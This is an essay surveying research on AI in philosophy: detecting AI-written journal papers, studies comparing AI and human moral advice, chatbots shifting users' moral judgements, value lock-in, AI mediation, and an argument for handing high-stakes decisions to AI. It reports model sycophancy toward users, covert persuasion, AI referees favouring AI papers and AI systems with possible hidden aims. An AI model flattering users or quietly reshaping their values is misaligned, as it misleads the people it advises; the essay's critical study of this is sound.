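Under ordinary review, knowing whether a person or an AI wrote a published paper still helps readers a lot in judging its quality, so Grumpy Logician is right. Miller's position gets stronger as referees get stricter. If the human and AI submissions were equally good to begin with, knowing who wrote a paper wouldn't help readers judge it, either before review or after publication. Schwitzgebel's case therefore depends on his claim that experts think better than models, and it will weaken if models catch up.

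### Can an editor tell?

Eli Alshanetsky accepts that an expert's choice of words is valuable evidence, but objects that journals can't verify who chose the words. Editors would have to rely on authors' pledges and their own hunches, so authors would need either a reputation for honesty or a prose style that a particular group of editors takes for human. He points out that rules against plagiarism work better because editors can trace the source. Another commenter replies that editors can still reject the obvious cases, and that announcing a ban will deter some people from submitting AI-written papers.

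Detection has become easier since 2024, when editors of the journal *Dialectica* asked other philosophers how to handle suspicious submissions. Daily Nous' *AI Generated Content and Academic Journals* (2024) reports that one of their difficulties was that it was unclear how well detection software worked. *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated* (Noichl, 2026) used a much better detector, set to wrongly flag only 1% of papers from 2021 and 2022, nearly all of which predate ChatGPT. It estimated that about 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance.

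If the detector works as well on recent papers, false alarms account for only about one of those 12 percentage points. It is harder to say what the authors used AI for, because detectors have trouble distinguishing text that a model wrote from text that it translated or polished. The setting is also too loose for accusing individuals, since a journal that received 1,000 entirely human papers a year would wrongly flag about ten. Pangram, a commercial detector, reports a false-positive rate of one in 10,000.

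Models can now often identify human authors as well. *What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia* (Weinberg, 2026) discusses a preprint reporting that Claude Fable 5.2, given a single text and no internet access, identified who wrote 56% of a set of private peer reviews. An editor might use this to check whether a paper's supposed author wrote it. But a referee could use it to find out whose paper they are reading, and acceptance would then depend partly on the author's reputation.

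### Why an acceptance is hard to interpret

Authors rarely admit to using AI. Researchers at Peking University examined more than 75,000 scientific papers published since 2023 and found that only 76 disclosed the use of AI writing tools, although 70% of journals had clear rules on AI use. Only one in 40 of the papers suspected of using such tools disclosed it, according to Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026). The study also found that journals' policies did not reduce undisclosed use (The Scientist, *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*). Loi blames incentives, since journals require authors to disclose AI assistance but disclosing it harms their reputation, especially if the assistance was substantial.

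Nobody can count AI's successes in philosophy journals, because bans keep out honest authors who would have disclosed AI's part in a paper, and the work of authors who hide it passes for entirely human. Nobody can count the failures either, although Weinberg reports that AI-generated submissions have flooded some journals. Without the number of rejections, a single acceptance means little. If each AI-written paper had a 1% chance, 200 submissions would produce at least one acceptance about 87% of the time.

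Acceptance is also a less reliable sign of human approval if some referees are models. Daily Nous' *Illicit Use of AI by Philosophers Refereeing for Journals* reports that some philosophy referees appear to be using AI. AI reviewers in *LLM-REVal* favoured AI-written papers. If they do the same in philosophy, undisclosed AI referees could make AI-written papers seem better than human readers would judge them to be.

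### Betting on an acceptance

Timothy Scriven's question on Manifold, *By the end of 2028 will AI be able to write an original article...*, asks whether a prestigious philosophy journal will accept one. His conditions exclude many of the easy ways to succeed:

- The journal must be on a list that includes *Philosophical Review*, *Noûs* and *Mind*.
- The paper must have at least 3,000 words and be a standard philosophical article, not a largely mathematical or empirical one.
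- AI must write all of it and choose the topic, though people may make changes to satisfy referees and editors.
- Neither the referees nor the editor may know that AI wrote it.

Goldstein's article does not qualify because he supplied the thesis, the editors knew about Claude, and *Philosophy & Public Affairs* is not on the list. The AI system may make any number of attempts, provided it follows normal rules such as not sending a journal two papers at once. An acceptance counts even if the journal withdraws the paper after learning who wrote it.

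The market's probability has been 49% and 45% at different times. One trader objected that an academic would have to risk their career by posing as the author and then confess. The price therefore depends both on whether AI will be able to write such a paper and on whether someone would submit it and own up. A 90% chance of the first and a 50% chance of the second, given the first, would produce a price of 45%, as would the reverse. Two of the journals on the list, *Ergo* and *Philosophers' Imprint*, were in Noichl's sample. A paper that meets every condition could already be in print without anyone but its supposed author knowing.

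Journal editors could test AI-written philosophy without anyone having to lie to advance a career. The editors-in-chief of *Mind*, *Noûs*, *Philosophical Review* and several other journals plan to meet at New York University in April 2027 to discuss how the profession should respond to AI. They could let an independent group submit a fixed number of AI-written papers to their journals over a year. Referees would agree in advance that they might receive some of these papers, and the group would pay them for their time. The group would withdraw accepted papers before publication and publish every decision the journals made. Philosophers could then compare AI's acceptance rate with that of human authors at the same journals.

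## Is AI's moral advice better, or only better liked?

Most people who ask an AI system a moral question are not philosophers and want help with something in their own lives. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly half of the respondents under 30 in one survey had asked AI for relationship advice. Suppose one of them asks whether to tell a friend that her partner is unfaithful, and likes the answer. The reasoning behind the answer may still be bad, and even if it is good, the person may judge the next case of this kind no better than before. Studies therefore need to test separately whether users like the advice, whether its reasoning is sound and how it affects them, but many of the best-known studies have measured only whether users like it.

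### GPT-4 against undergraduates

The philosopher Colin Allen and his colleagues proposed a Moral Turing Test, in which a judge reads a person's and a machine's answers to moral questions and tries to tell which is which. A machine could fail this test by answering better than a person, so they also suggested a comparative version, in which the judge decides whose answers are morally better.

*Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) reports modified forms of both tests, run with GPT-4. The researchers used ten short stories about bad behaviour, such as robbing a man at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course had explained in a few sentences why each act was or wasn't wrong. The researchers kept the best of these explanations but gave GPT-4 only one attempt at each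 story.

The 286 participants, recruited to represent American adults, compared the two explanations of each act without knowing that AI had written any. For each of ten qualities, they picked one explanation or stated no preference. A participant's score for a quality was the number of pairs in which they favoured the AI minus the number in which they favoured the human, so it could run from −10 to 10. The AI's average lead was 3.0 pairs on intelligence and 2.1 on which explanation people agreed with, and there was no difference on compassion. Across all ten qualities, the median lead was 1.4, so a typical participant did not lean very far towards the AI. Aharoni and colleagues report a large effect size (*r* = 0.64), but this figure reflects how consistently participants leaned towards the AI rather than how far.

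Before the researchers mentioned AI, only seven participants guessed that a machine had written some of the answers. After learning that each pair contained a chatbot's answer, participants identified it about 71% of the time. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test but failed the ordinary one. Most participants said that word choice and length had helped them, and GPT-4's answers were a quarter longer on average. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply to the study, attributes GPT-4's high ratings to style as well.

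Whatever explains the ratings, the stories limit what the ratings can show. The student and GPT-4 both condemned the armed robber, and GPT-4 added that he had violated his victim's right to safety and personal autonomy. Participants almost certainly believed already that the robbery was wrong, so they were judging how well each writer explained a verdict they shared.

### GPT-4o against the Ethicist

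Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University, is a much harder comparison for AI than an undergraduate. He answers readers' dilemmas in the New York Times column *The Ethicist*. Danica Dillion and three colleagues had 900 people rate advice from Appiah and from GPT-4o on 50 dilemmas. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that people rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, with no significant difference in nuance. In a companion study, 501 American adults rated moral explanations by GPT-3.5 slightly above explanations written by people. Participants in both studies often recognised the AI's text. GPT-4o also used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which could explain part of its lead.

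Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, objects that people who read quickly may struggle to accept an answer Appiah has thought about at length. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, he calls it "wrongheaded" to trust their average judgement over Appiah's. One remedy is to ask better-qualified readers. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) recruited scholars and clergy, as well as MBA students and laypeople. They chose 20 of Appiah's columns published after GPT-4's release, so the model could not have learned his answers. They also gave it one of his replies to imitate, which reduced the difference in style.

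The two sources' average usefulness ratings differed by only about 0.1 on a scale from 1 to 7. When readers had to choose, they preferred GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. The scholars and clergy chose it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them took part in this comparison, so chance could explain their preference. The experts did not find GPT-4's advice clearly worse, which partly answers Marcus, but good writing may have impressed them too. Terwiesch himself says it is hard to separate the quality of a model's moral advice from how skillfully the model delivers it.

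People's opinion of AI also affects these scores. In a second experiment with 642 people, Meincke and colleagues asked some participants whose advice they would want before they had seen any, and they chose AI only 27% of the time. Other participants read both pieces of advice and chose the more useful one. They chose the AI's 47% of the time when they were told the sources and 54% when they were not. The gap between 27% and 47% is hard to interpret because the two groups answered different questions. The gap between 47% and 54% is clearer, since only the labels changed.

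Similarly, *A moral Turing test* found that people agreed less with judgements they believed came from AI, regardless of the actual source. An adviser's popularity can therefore rise or fall by several points without any change in its advice. In emotionally difficult cases, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley, people still agreed more with the answers of one older OpenAI model than with human answers.

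### Can models reconstruct a moral argument?

A test of soundness has to examine the steps between a moral principle and a verdict. *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) uses arguments from Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy articles on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. A model extracted each argument's premises and conclusion, and experts removed about a third of the arguments as badly formed.

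One sample question describes a machine that guarantees its user maximum pleasure but cuts them off from reality. The premises are that refusing the machine would be irrational if pleasure and pain were all that mattered, and that refusing is not irrational. The model has to work out the conclusion that pleasure is not the only thing of intrinsic value. In other questions, the model gets the conclusion and has to supply the premises.

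Another model then compared the answers with the reference arguments. Each answer received an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's claims that match the reference) with recall (the share of the reference claims that the model found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Twelve frontier models scored between 0.39 and 0.51. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first and DeepSeek-R1 last. All did better at finding premises than conclusions.

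A model could score this low without making any mistake in moral reasoning. The instructions asked for all the conclusions that the premises support, but the reference answer contained only one. A model that listed four conclusions, including the one in the reference answer, would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 1/4, giving an F1 of 0.4. A model that split a conclusion such as "deception and breaking promises are wrong" into two correct halves could score 0, because neither half matched the whole.

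Kierans and colleagues used five newer models to test how much of the problem came from the format. When they told Claude Opus 4.5 how many premises to find, its F1 for premises rose from 0.51 to 0.66, and other models improved by similar amounts. Explaining what counts as an argument also helped most models. Demanding a single conclusion was riskier, since Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on those questions fell to 0.20. When every model got the same improved instructions, the average rose from 0.51 to 0.58. With the instructions that suited each model best, all five reached 0.65 to 0.68, although choosing the best result afterwards exaggerates the improvement. The number of premises is also a hint about the argument, so some of the gain may have come from making the task easier.

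In another follow-up, the researchers removed the encyclopedia passage and gave the models only the premises. Scores barely fell and often rose, apparently because the models already knew these famous arguments. This makes the benchmark a weaker test of reasoning, since a high score might show only that a model remembers a moral argument, and a low score doesn't show that it can't follow one. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can apply a theory to a new case. They also have no human scores for comparison, and their AI grader agreed only moderately with a human grader.

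Consistency is a more basic requirement, since an adviser who gives opposite verdicts on the same case must be wrong at least once. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* reports that an early version of ChatGPT gave inconsistent moral advice and swayed people anyway. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next, a change that users had no say in and may not have noticed.

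### How conversations change people's judgements

A model can move people's moral judgements towards either of two rival theories. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, set up one version of GPT-4o to reason from deontological principles and another from utilitarian ones. In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots before judging it again, and two weeks after that they judged all 20 alone again.

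In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act would bring about a better outcome, so the two theories conflict. In the other ten, the harm would do too little good, and both theories reject it. The comparison makes it possible to estimate a person's utilitarian inclination *u* and deontological inclination *d* separately:

share of harmful acts rejected when the theories agree = *u* + (1 − *u*)*d*

share of harmful acts rejected when they conflict = (1 − *u*)*d*

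Someone who rejects nine of the ten acts on which the theories agree and five of the ten on which they conflict has a *u* of 0.4 and a *d* of about 0.83, so a person can score high on both.

Each chatbot strengthened the inclination that matched its principles and left the other roughly unchanged. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues conclude that participants had internalised the arguments, but some may just have remembered their earlier decisions, since the dilemmas were the same each time.

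Both chatbots changed people's minds, but the two shifts favour opposite verdicts when the theories conflict, so they can't both have made those verdicts more accurate. A lasting change of mind after talking to a model is therefore no evidence of moral improvement. Models may also be able to change people's judgments without giving arguments. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), ChatGPT advised people against sacrificing one life to save five, and its advice influenced them whether or not it came with a reason.

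In Lyu and colleagues' second experiment, 274 Americans judged the dilemmas with or without a chatbot and then considered 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not discussed. The deontological chatbot strengthened people's deontological inclination, and the analysis linked this to less willingness to vote for each of the policies, which included abortion freedom, the death penalty, mandatory vaccination and firearm restrictions. The utilitarian chatbot had no comparable effect. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people had become more worried about doing wrong by acting, and so preferred to leave things as they were. If so, the conversations may have made people more cautious without helping them distinguish good policies from bad ones. The evidence for the link with voting is weaker than the evidence for the change in inclination, because the researchers could randomly assign people to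 chatbots but not to inclinations.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot made some moral judgements more lenient and others stricter. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong rated the immorality of various acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed badly, on a nine-point scale. The chatbot then argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. For comparison, another chatbot discussed some of the acts neutrally.

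Among the 26 people who received both kinds of argument, the average rating of the more serious acts fell from 7.5 to 7.0 over two weeks, while the average for the milder acts rose from 3.2 to 4.7. The gap shrank from 4.3 points to 2.3. If these people had been right to see a large moral difference, the chatbot made their judgement worse.

Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people repeat them, and the chatbot always pushed in that direction, so drift alone could have produced the change. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled this out. They also infer that participants didn't notice the persuasion, because they found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. That inference is weak, since people can notice an attempt to persuade them and still like whoever is making it. But the similar scores show that users' opinions of a chatbot may not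 reveal that it is changing their values.

### Taking the user's side

Many ordinary chatbots tend to side with the user. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on several kinds of personal question, and the version of their study in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of models to give users the answers they want to hear.

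One of the tests used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts where the community had decided the poster was in the wrong. The models took the poster's side in 51% of these cases. Reddit's voters are not moral authorities, but they blamed the poster after hearing only the poster's side of the story, which makes their verdict more telling. Because every poster had been judged to be in the wrong, the test could detect only excessive leniency. A model that was often too harsh on innocent people would have done well.

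The preprint also describes an experiment in which 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or a less agreeable one. On seven-point scales, those with the sycophantic model considered themselves 1.03 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. But they rated its answers 0.46 points higher for quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They may have been less willing to repair the relationship because the sycophantic model mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. The experiment compared two kinds of AI, so it can't show whether people would have done better by asking a friend or nobody.

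If two flatmates quarrel over a broken promise and each asks such a model for advice, both may come away more certain that the other is to blame. Both could rate the advice highly even though it made their quarrel worse.

An example with invented numbers shows how approval could favour the worse adviser even without flattering language. Suppose a user is right about 70% of yes-or-no moral questions, and an adviser is right about 90%, with independent errors. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens

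0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of the time.

Suppose a user would be right on 70% of questions without advice. A sycophantic adviser who always agrees with them leaves them at 70%, while following a second adviser would make them right 90% of the time. If users give high ratings to advice they agree with, they will still prefer the sycophant. Cheng and colleagues warn that developers who train models on such ratings may make the models more sycophantic.

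People can also give high ratings to advice that has no effect on them. Someone may rate GPT-4's elegant explanation of why armed robbery is wrong above a student's without changing what they believe or do.

### Advisers that ask questions

Some philosophers want to build "artificial moral advisors", AI systems that help people reach moral judgements. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, in *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, distinguish two ways such a system could teach. An "authority machine" gives users verdicts to accept, while an "inspiration machine" gives them something to think about. Telling someone that it is raining and pointing out of the window both inform them, but only pointing lets them see the rain for themselves.

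If someone opposes animal suffering but eats factory-farmed chicken, an AI acting as a moral authority might tell them to order something else. The philosophers Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers instead propose a Socratic advisor, which would ask how the meal fits their principles and whether they know how farms treat chickens. It would point out contradictions, doubtful facts and signs of bias, and leave the person to work towards reflective equilibrium.

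Landes and colleagues prefer this design because it can produce understanding. Someone who understands *why* stealing from a friend is wrong can recognise the same wrong in an unfamiliar case, while someone who has only accepted a verdict may have to ask again. An inspiration machine also doesn't need to be a reliable authority, which is a considerable advantage on conceptual questions, where nobody can certify that a model gives the right answers. In one of their examples, a colleague's joke that a biologist has messed up her statistics leads her to check them and find a real mistake.

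The persuasion experiments suggest that conversation alone will not keep people's judgement independent. Lyu and colleagues' participants talked through each dilemma with a chatbot and made the final decision themselves, but their judgements still moved towards the chatbot's principles. An advisor that asks only about consequences could have a similar effect without recommending anything. Landes and colleagues accept that a pointed question, such as "are you sure you want to order steak?", can work as a verdict. They also admit that users may find it tiring, uncomfortable or even infuriating to have their inconsistencies exposed, so a company that chose between designs by user ratings might drop the Socratic one.

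Researchers could compare the designs directly by randomly giving people an advisor that asks questions, one that gives verdicts, or no advisor, then testing everyone a month later on new cases without AI. Even if the cases have no agreed answers, researchers could check whether people notice when a new fact matters, ignore irrelevant details such as the order of the options, and hold both sides of a quarrel to the same standard.

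### Losing moral skill

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, worries that people who let machines settle their moral problems will lose the ability to settle them. Landes and colleagues compare this "moral deskilling" to how drivers who always follow satellite navigation get worse at finding their own way. If the AI advisor stopped working, its users would be no better at moral judgement than before, and possibly worse. For similar reasons, the philosopher Sven Nyholm doubts that using AI truly enhances people. *Limitations of Computational Morality* discusses his view that it is easier to *act* as if one had a special form of intelligence by using AI than to become more intelligent.

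One reply is that people often give up old skills for more useful ones, and few drivers regret being unable to read a paper map. Landes and colleagues answer that map-reading is only a means to an end, while moral skill is valuable in itself, and no gain in cooking or driving could make up for losing it. Another reply is that AI can also build skill. In a footnote, Landes and colleagues cite research in which professional players of the board game Go improved after studying how AI systems play. But people don't get feedback on moral decisions that is as clear as winning or losing a game.

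The most direct reply is that good conduct matters more than the skill behind it. If an advisor persuades a careless employer to stop underpaying the staff, the staff benefit whether or not the employer understands why it was wrong. Some writers go further and suggest that machines should guide human decisions, because machines are tireless, consistent and impartial. Dietrich, who sees no progress in philosophy, even argued in 2001 that morally superior machines should eventually replace people. Landes and colleagues would grant that the employer's conduct had improved, but they count it as moral enhancement only if the employer's motives improved too. The staff have good reason to care more about their pay than about the employer's motives. But relying on the advisor is safe for them only while its advice is sound, and an employer without moral skill would find it hard to notice bad advice.

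It is uncertain how quickly people would lose the skill of moral reasoning. The comparison with navigation may exaggerate the danger, because a driver can use navigation on every journey, while someone who asks a model about one hard dilemma a month still makes many smaller moral decisions unaided. People who already take their moral views from a priest or a parent may lose little by consulting a model instead. The risk is greatest for someone who used to think moral problems through and now asks a model every time.

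## Could AI speed up moral progress in a society, and could we measure it?

A society's morals change when many people alter what they accept, or when laws and institutions change, and either can take decades. In the early 2000s, for example, people in the United States began to question whether the system for distributing donated kidneys was fair to older patients. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, recounts how patients and experts debated the trade-offs until a formula weighing ten factors replaced the old system. Doctors and patient groups widely praised the new formula, but the process took 20 years.

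AI might shorten such a process in several ways, and each would count as progress only under certain conditions:

| Route | What AI would do | When the result would be progress |
|---|---|---|
| Finding inconsistencies | Search laws and attitudes for similar cases that people treat differently | People give up the worse of the two practices |
| Supplying facts | Report how a practice affects those whom most people rarely think about | The facts are true, and people care enough to act on them |
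| Helping groups deliberate | Summarise opinions and propose common ground | People change their minds for good reasons, and the group considers everyone affected |
| Taking over decisions | Decide in place of voters and officials | The decisions are better and stay better, and someone can correct mistakes |

A country that punishes cruelty to dogs but lets farmers confine pigs in narrow crates could become consistent by protecting the pigs or by legalising cruelty to dogs. A model can point out the conflict in seconds, but choosing between the two remedies takes a moral judgement.

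Facts may also change people's moral attitudes less than one would hope. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) gives the example of wild animals, which make up almost all sentient beings. Most people have never considered whether wild animals' suffering matters, and the essay predicts that most wouldn't care much even if a superintelligent AI told them it did.

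AI may make people more responsive to one another's experiences. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes a system in which an AI interviewer asks people how a policy has affected them, and a display shows their stories alongside predicted support for the policy. In a randomised experiment, 181 people learned of decisions that went against their wishes. Those who had used the display considered the decisions more legitimate and reported understanding other people's perspectives better. This is useful in a democracy, where most decisions go against some people's wishes, but the same display could also make people more willing to accept an unjust decision.

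### Nine centuries of changing values

If moral change follows patterns, a model might learn them from history. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, built a set of tests for this idea because they worry that AI systems trained on present-day text and ratings will reinforce present-day moral mistakes. They collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022, nearly all of it in English. To stand in for people of the past, they trained 18 models, a small and a large version of Meta's Llama 3 for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, on that century's texts. They asked the models 5,104 questions about moral choices and worldviews, then condensed each model's answers into 19 numbers to calculate how similar two models' values were.

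In the tests, another AI system moves through the centuries and learns from the stand-ins' answers. It has three tasks:

- **Following:** match the values of the current century.
- **Predicting:** match the values of later centuries.
- **Co-evolving:** influence the stand-ins, which now also learn from the AI system, so that their values come close to those of later centuries.

Qiu and colleagues compared methods that retrain the AI system on each new century's preferences with methods that also extend recent trends into the future. On the prediction task, a method that only retrains scored highest, at 31.7, while the best trend-extending method scored 31.3. With a different training technique, extending trends scored higher, 29.5 to 23.3. The researchers call these results exploratory. They also found that the stand-ins reflected historical trends only to a limited extent, perhaps because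 Meta had already trained Llama 3 on vast amounts of modern text.

A more basic problem is that the top score goes to a system with present-day values. For each century, Qiu and colleagues take the AI system's best match with that century or any later one. The score for predicting is the sum of these best matches. Suppose a system's similarity to the nineteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries is 1, 0.8 and 0.6. It scores 1 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.4 for those centuries. A system with the opposite pattern, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, because its perfect match with the twenty-first century counts every time. The scoring therefore treats later values as better, although Qiu and colleagues say they make no assumptions about the direction of moral progress. A system that condemned a practice people still accept today would lose points for it, even if it was right.

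Predicting moral change is therefore different from recognising improvement. A shrewd observer in Germany in 1930 might have predicted that the state would soon persecute Jews by law, without thinking this an improvement. A series with one model per century would hardly show such a reversal. *Bounded Morality* (2026) defines progress as better performance on a fixed moral objective, so it doesn't rely on dates. If the objective is to have fewer people in slavery, an increase is a setback in any century. But a fixed objective can't measure the progress people make by adopting a better one, as they did when they stopped regarding slaves as property.

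### When models and users learn from each other

Value lock-in occurs when a society's values become fixed and can no longer be corrected. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary use of chatbots could cause it. Models learn opinions from what people write and which answers they prefer. Users then adopt some of the model's opinions, and developers train the next version on what those users write. A user may take the model's agreement as independent confirmation when it partly reflects opinions the model learned from users.

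Their mathematical model has one AI system and *N* − 1 users, who all try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each user keeps making new measurements, which contain random errors. The AI system gives each user's stated belief a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the AI system's belief a weight of λ₂, where 1 means as much trust as in one's own belief. Everyone ends up confident in a wrong answer if

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

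With 100 users and both weights at 0.2, the left side is 4, so the confidence that users pass to the AI system returns to them four times as strong each round. New measurements add evidence only at a steady rate, so the amplified errors from the earliest rounds soon outweigh them. With both weights at 0.05, the left side is 0.25, so the returned confidence shrinks each round and users find the right answer.

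Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each individual's opinion less weight as a group grows, so the condition may not be as easy to meet with millions of users as it looks. Users in the model also never suspect that the AI is echoing users' beliefs, whereas real people can check facts elsewhere. The unknown quantity in the model has a true value, but anti-realists deny that moral questions have one.

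The researchers also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano played people with opinions on a topic from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy played an expert whose opinion, without the group knowing, was based on theirs. On all four topics tested, the group's opinions converged near one end of the scale. But the group never received new evidence, and the instructions specified how much its members should trust the expert, so the simulation shows how lock-in might happen but is weak evidence of how likely it is.

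The real-world evidence comes from 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT over a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. Variety fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards on all three dates when a new version of a model replaced an old one, as the hypothesis predicts. When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures of variety also fell after new versions arrived, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. The researchers don't know what caused the drops. People might, for instance, have started using the chatbot for different tasks without changing their convictions.

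A loss of diversity is not always bad. People's opinions about slavery vary much less than they did in 1750, and hardly anyone regrets this. Lock-in also requires that people could no longer correct the shared opinion if it were wrong, and a year of chat messages can't show that. AI can also increase diversity. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports that a bot did this even when it was labelled as AI.

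### An AI mediator in the UK

Citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen people discuss a public question, usually have only 50 to 200 members. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested whether an AI mediator could make these discussions quicker and easier to expand. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions. Across all the experiments, 5,734 people in the UK took part, mostly in groups of about five.

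1. Each member privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A model drafts many possible group statements. Another model predicts how each member would rank them, and a simulated election selects the drafts to show the group.
3. The members rank these drafts and write criticisms of the winner.
4. The system revises the statement in response, and the members vote again.

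In one experiment, a member of each group also wrote statements as a mediator, after some training and with a bonus promised for winning. The groups preferred the AI statement 56% of the time. The human mediators were not professionals, so the result doesn't show that the AI system would beat an experienced mediator.

The discussions also increased agreement. The researchers measured it as the percentage of a group on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other, and it rose by about eight points on average, enough to turn a 60–40 split into 64–36. Agreement did not rise when people only read one another's opinions, but it did in the rounds that human mediators won, so the benefit seems to come from mediation rather than from AI itself. The AI system's advantage is that it writes a statement in seconds, while a person needs several minutes.

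People in the minority made up 29% of the groups on average, and the system gave their opinions 29% of the weight in its first statements and 36% in its revised ones. Group members still moved towards the majority's position more often than away from it.

Tessler and colleagues then held a virtual assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%. Opinions on Brexit did not change. Whether the shift on asylum was moral progress is disputed, and agreement among participants can't settle the question. The groups did not include the asylum seekers themselves. The assembly also heard no expert testimony, and the system doesn't check facts, so participants could have agreed on a statement based on false information.

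Some critics reject the goal of agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that maximising consensus may conflict with the free exchange of reasons, and that Habermas never recommended steering deliberation towards consensus. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, object to treating political conflicts as problems for technology to solve. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that members may endorse it because they find the description fair. This answers part of the objection, but the system still selects statements by predicted approval, so it may select a vague compromise over an uncomfortable truth.

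*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a later trial. Between April and July 2024, the researchers used models to help more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders write joint statements, including demands to world leaders. At least 84% of the participants on each side agreed with the final statements. That is impressive during a war, but peacebuilders are much more willing to seek common ground than most people, and the trial had no comparison group.

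There may also be a limit to how much AI can speed up deliberation. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, want AI to translate, summarise and moderate for large numbers of people. But they argue that people need time to understand opposing views and revise their own, and that rushing this would destroy much of the value of deliberating. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes avoiding this limit by having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This would save a lot of time, but the people represented would not have heard the arguments and might have no reason to change their minds.

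### Handing decisions to AI

Bentham's Bulldog goes further and argues that people should eventually let AI systems make most high-stakes decisions. These systems would keep reflecting on ethics and revise their values when they found good reason to, instead of preserving the values of 2026. The essay argues that they could be more virtuous and intelligent than people, and quick enough to cope with very rapid technological change. Nearly every past society did things that people now consider monstrous, such as torturing prisoners, so present societies are probably making grave mistakes too. AI advice alone would correct few of them, because the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones people least want to correct.

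Bentham's Bulldog sets six conditions for this handoff. There must be strong evidence that the AI systems have no hidden aims. They must be good at philosophy, willing to change their values, stable in their preferences, and far more intelligent than people. They must also have proved themselves on smaller decisions, such as running a company. If there are no moral facts to discover, they should pursue a compromise between the views people would hold after reflection, with each view weighted by its number of supporters.

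One objection is that such a government would not be legitimate, however good its decisions were. Bentham's Bulldog replies that voters already hand decisions to representatives, and that the quality of the decisions may be what matters. But voters can remove a representative they dislike. Bentham's Bulldog also suggests that humans could keep control of the solar system while AI systems decide about the rest of the universe, and argues that most future minds may be digital, so denying them political rights would disenfranchise far more beings than handoff would. This last argument depends on whether digital minds can be conscious. A reader on Forethought's site also pointed out that if digital minds could vote, powerful people could produce millions of them to vote for what those people want.

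The same reader worried that anyone who gained control of the AI systems could rewrite their values and capture every institution at once. Bentham's Bulldog answered that AI systems controlled by corporations or states presumably wouldn't be virtuous, so they would fail the conditions. The reader replied that a company could build virtuous systems to encourage handoff and seize control afterwards. As a safeguard, the essay would require AI systems from several companies to agree on a plan, but this gives little protection if the systems share blind spots or if someone manipulates all of them.

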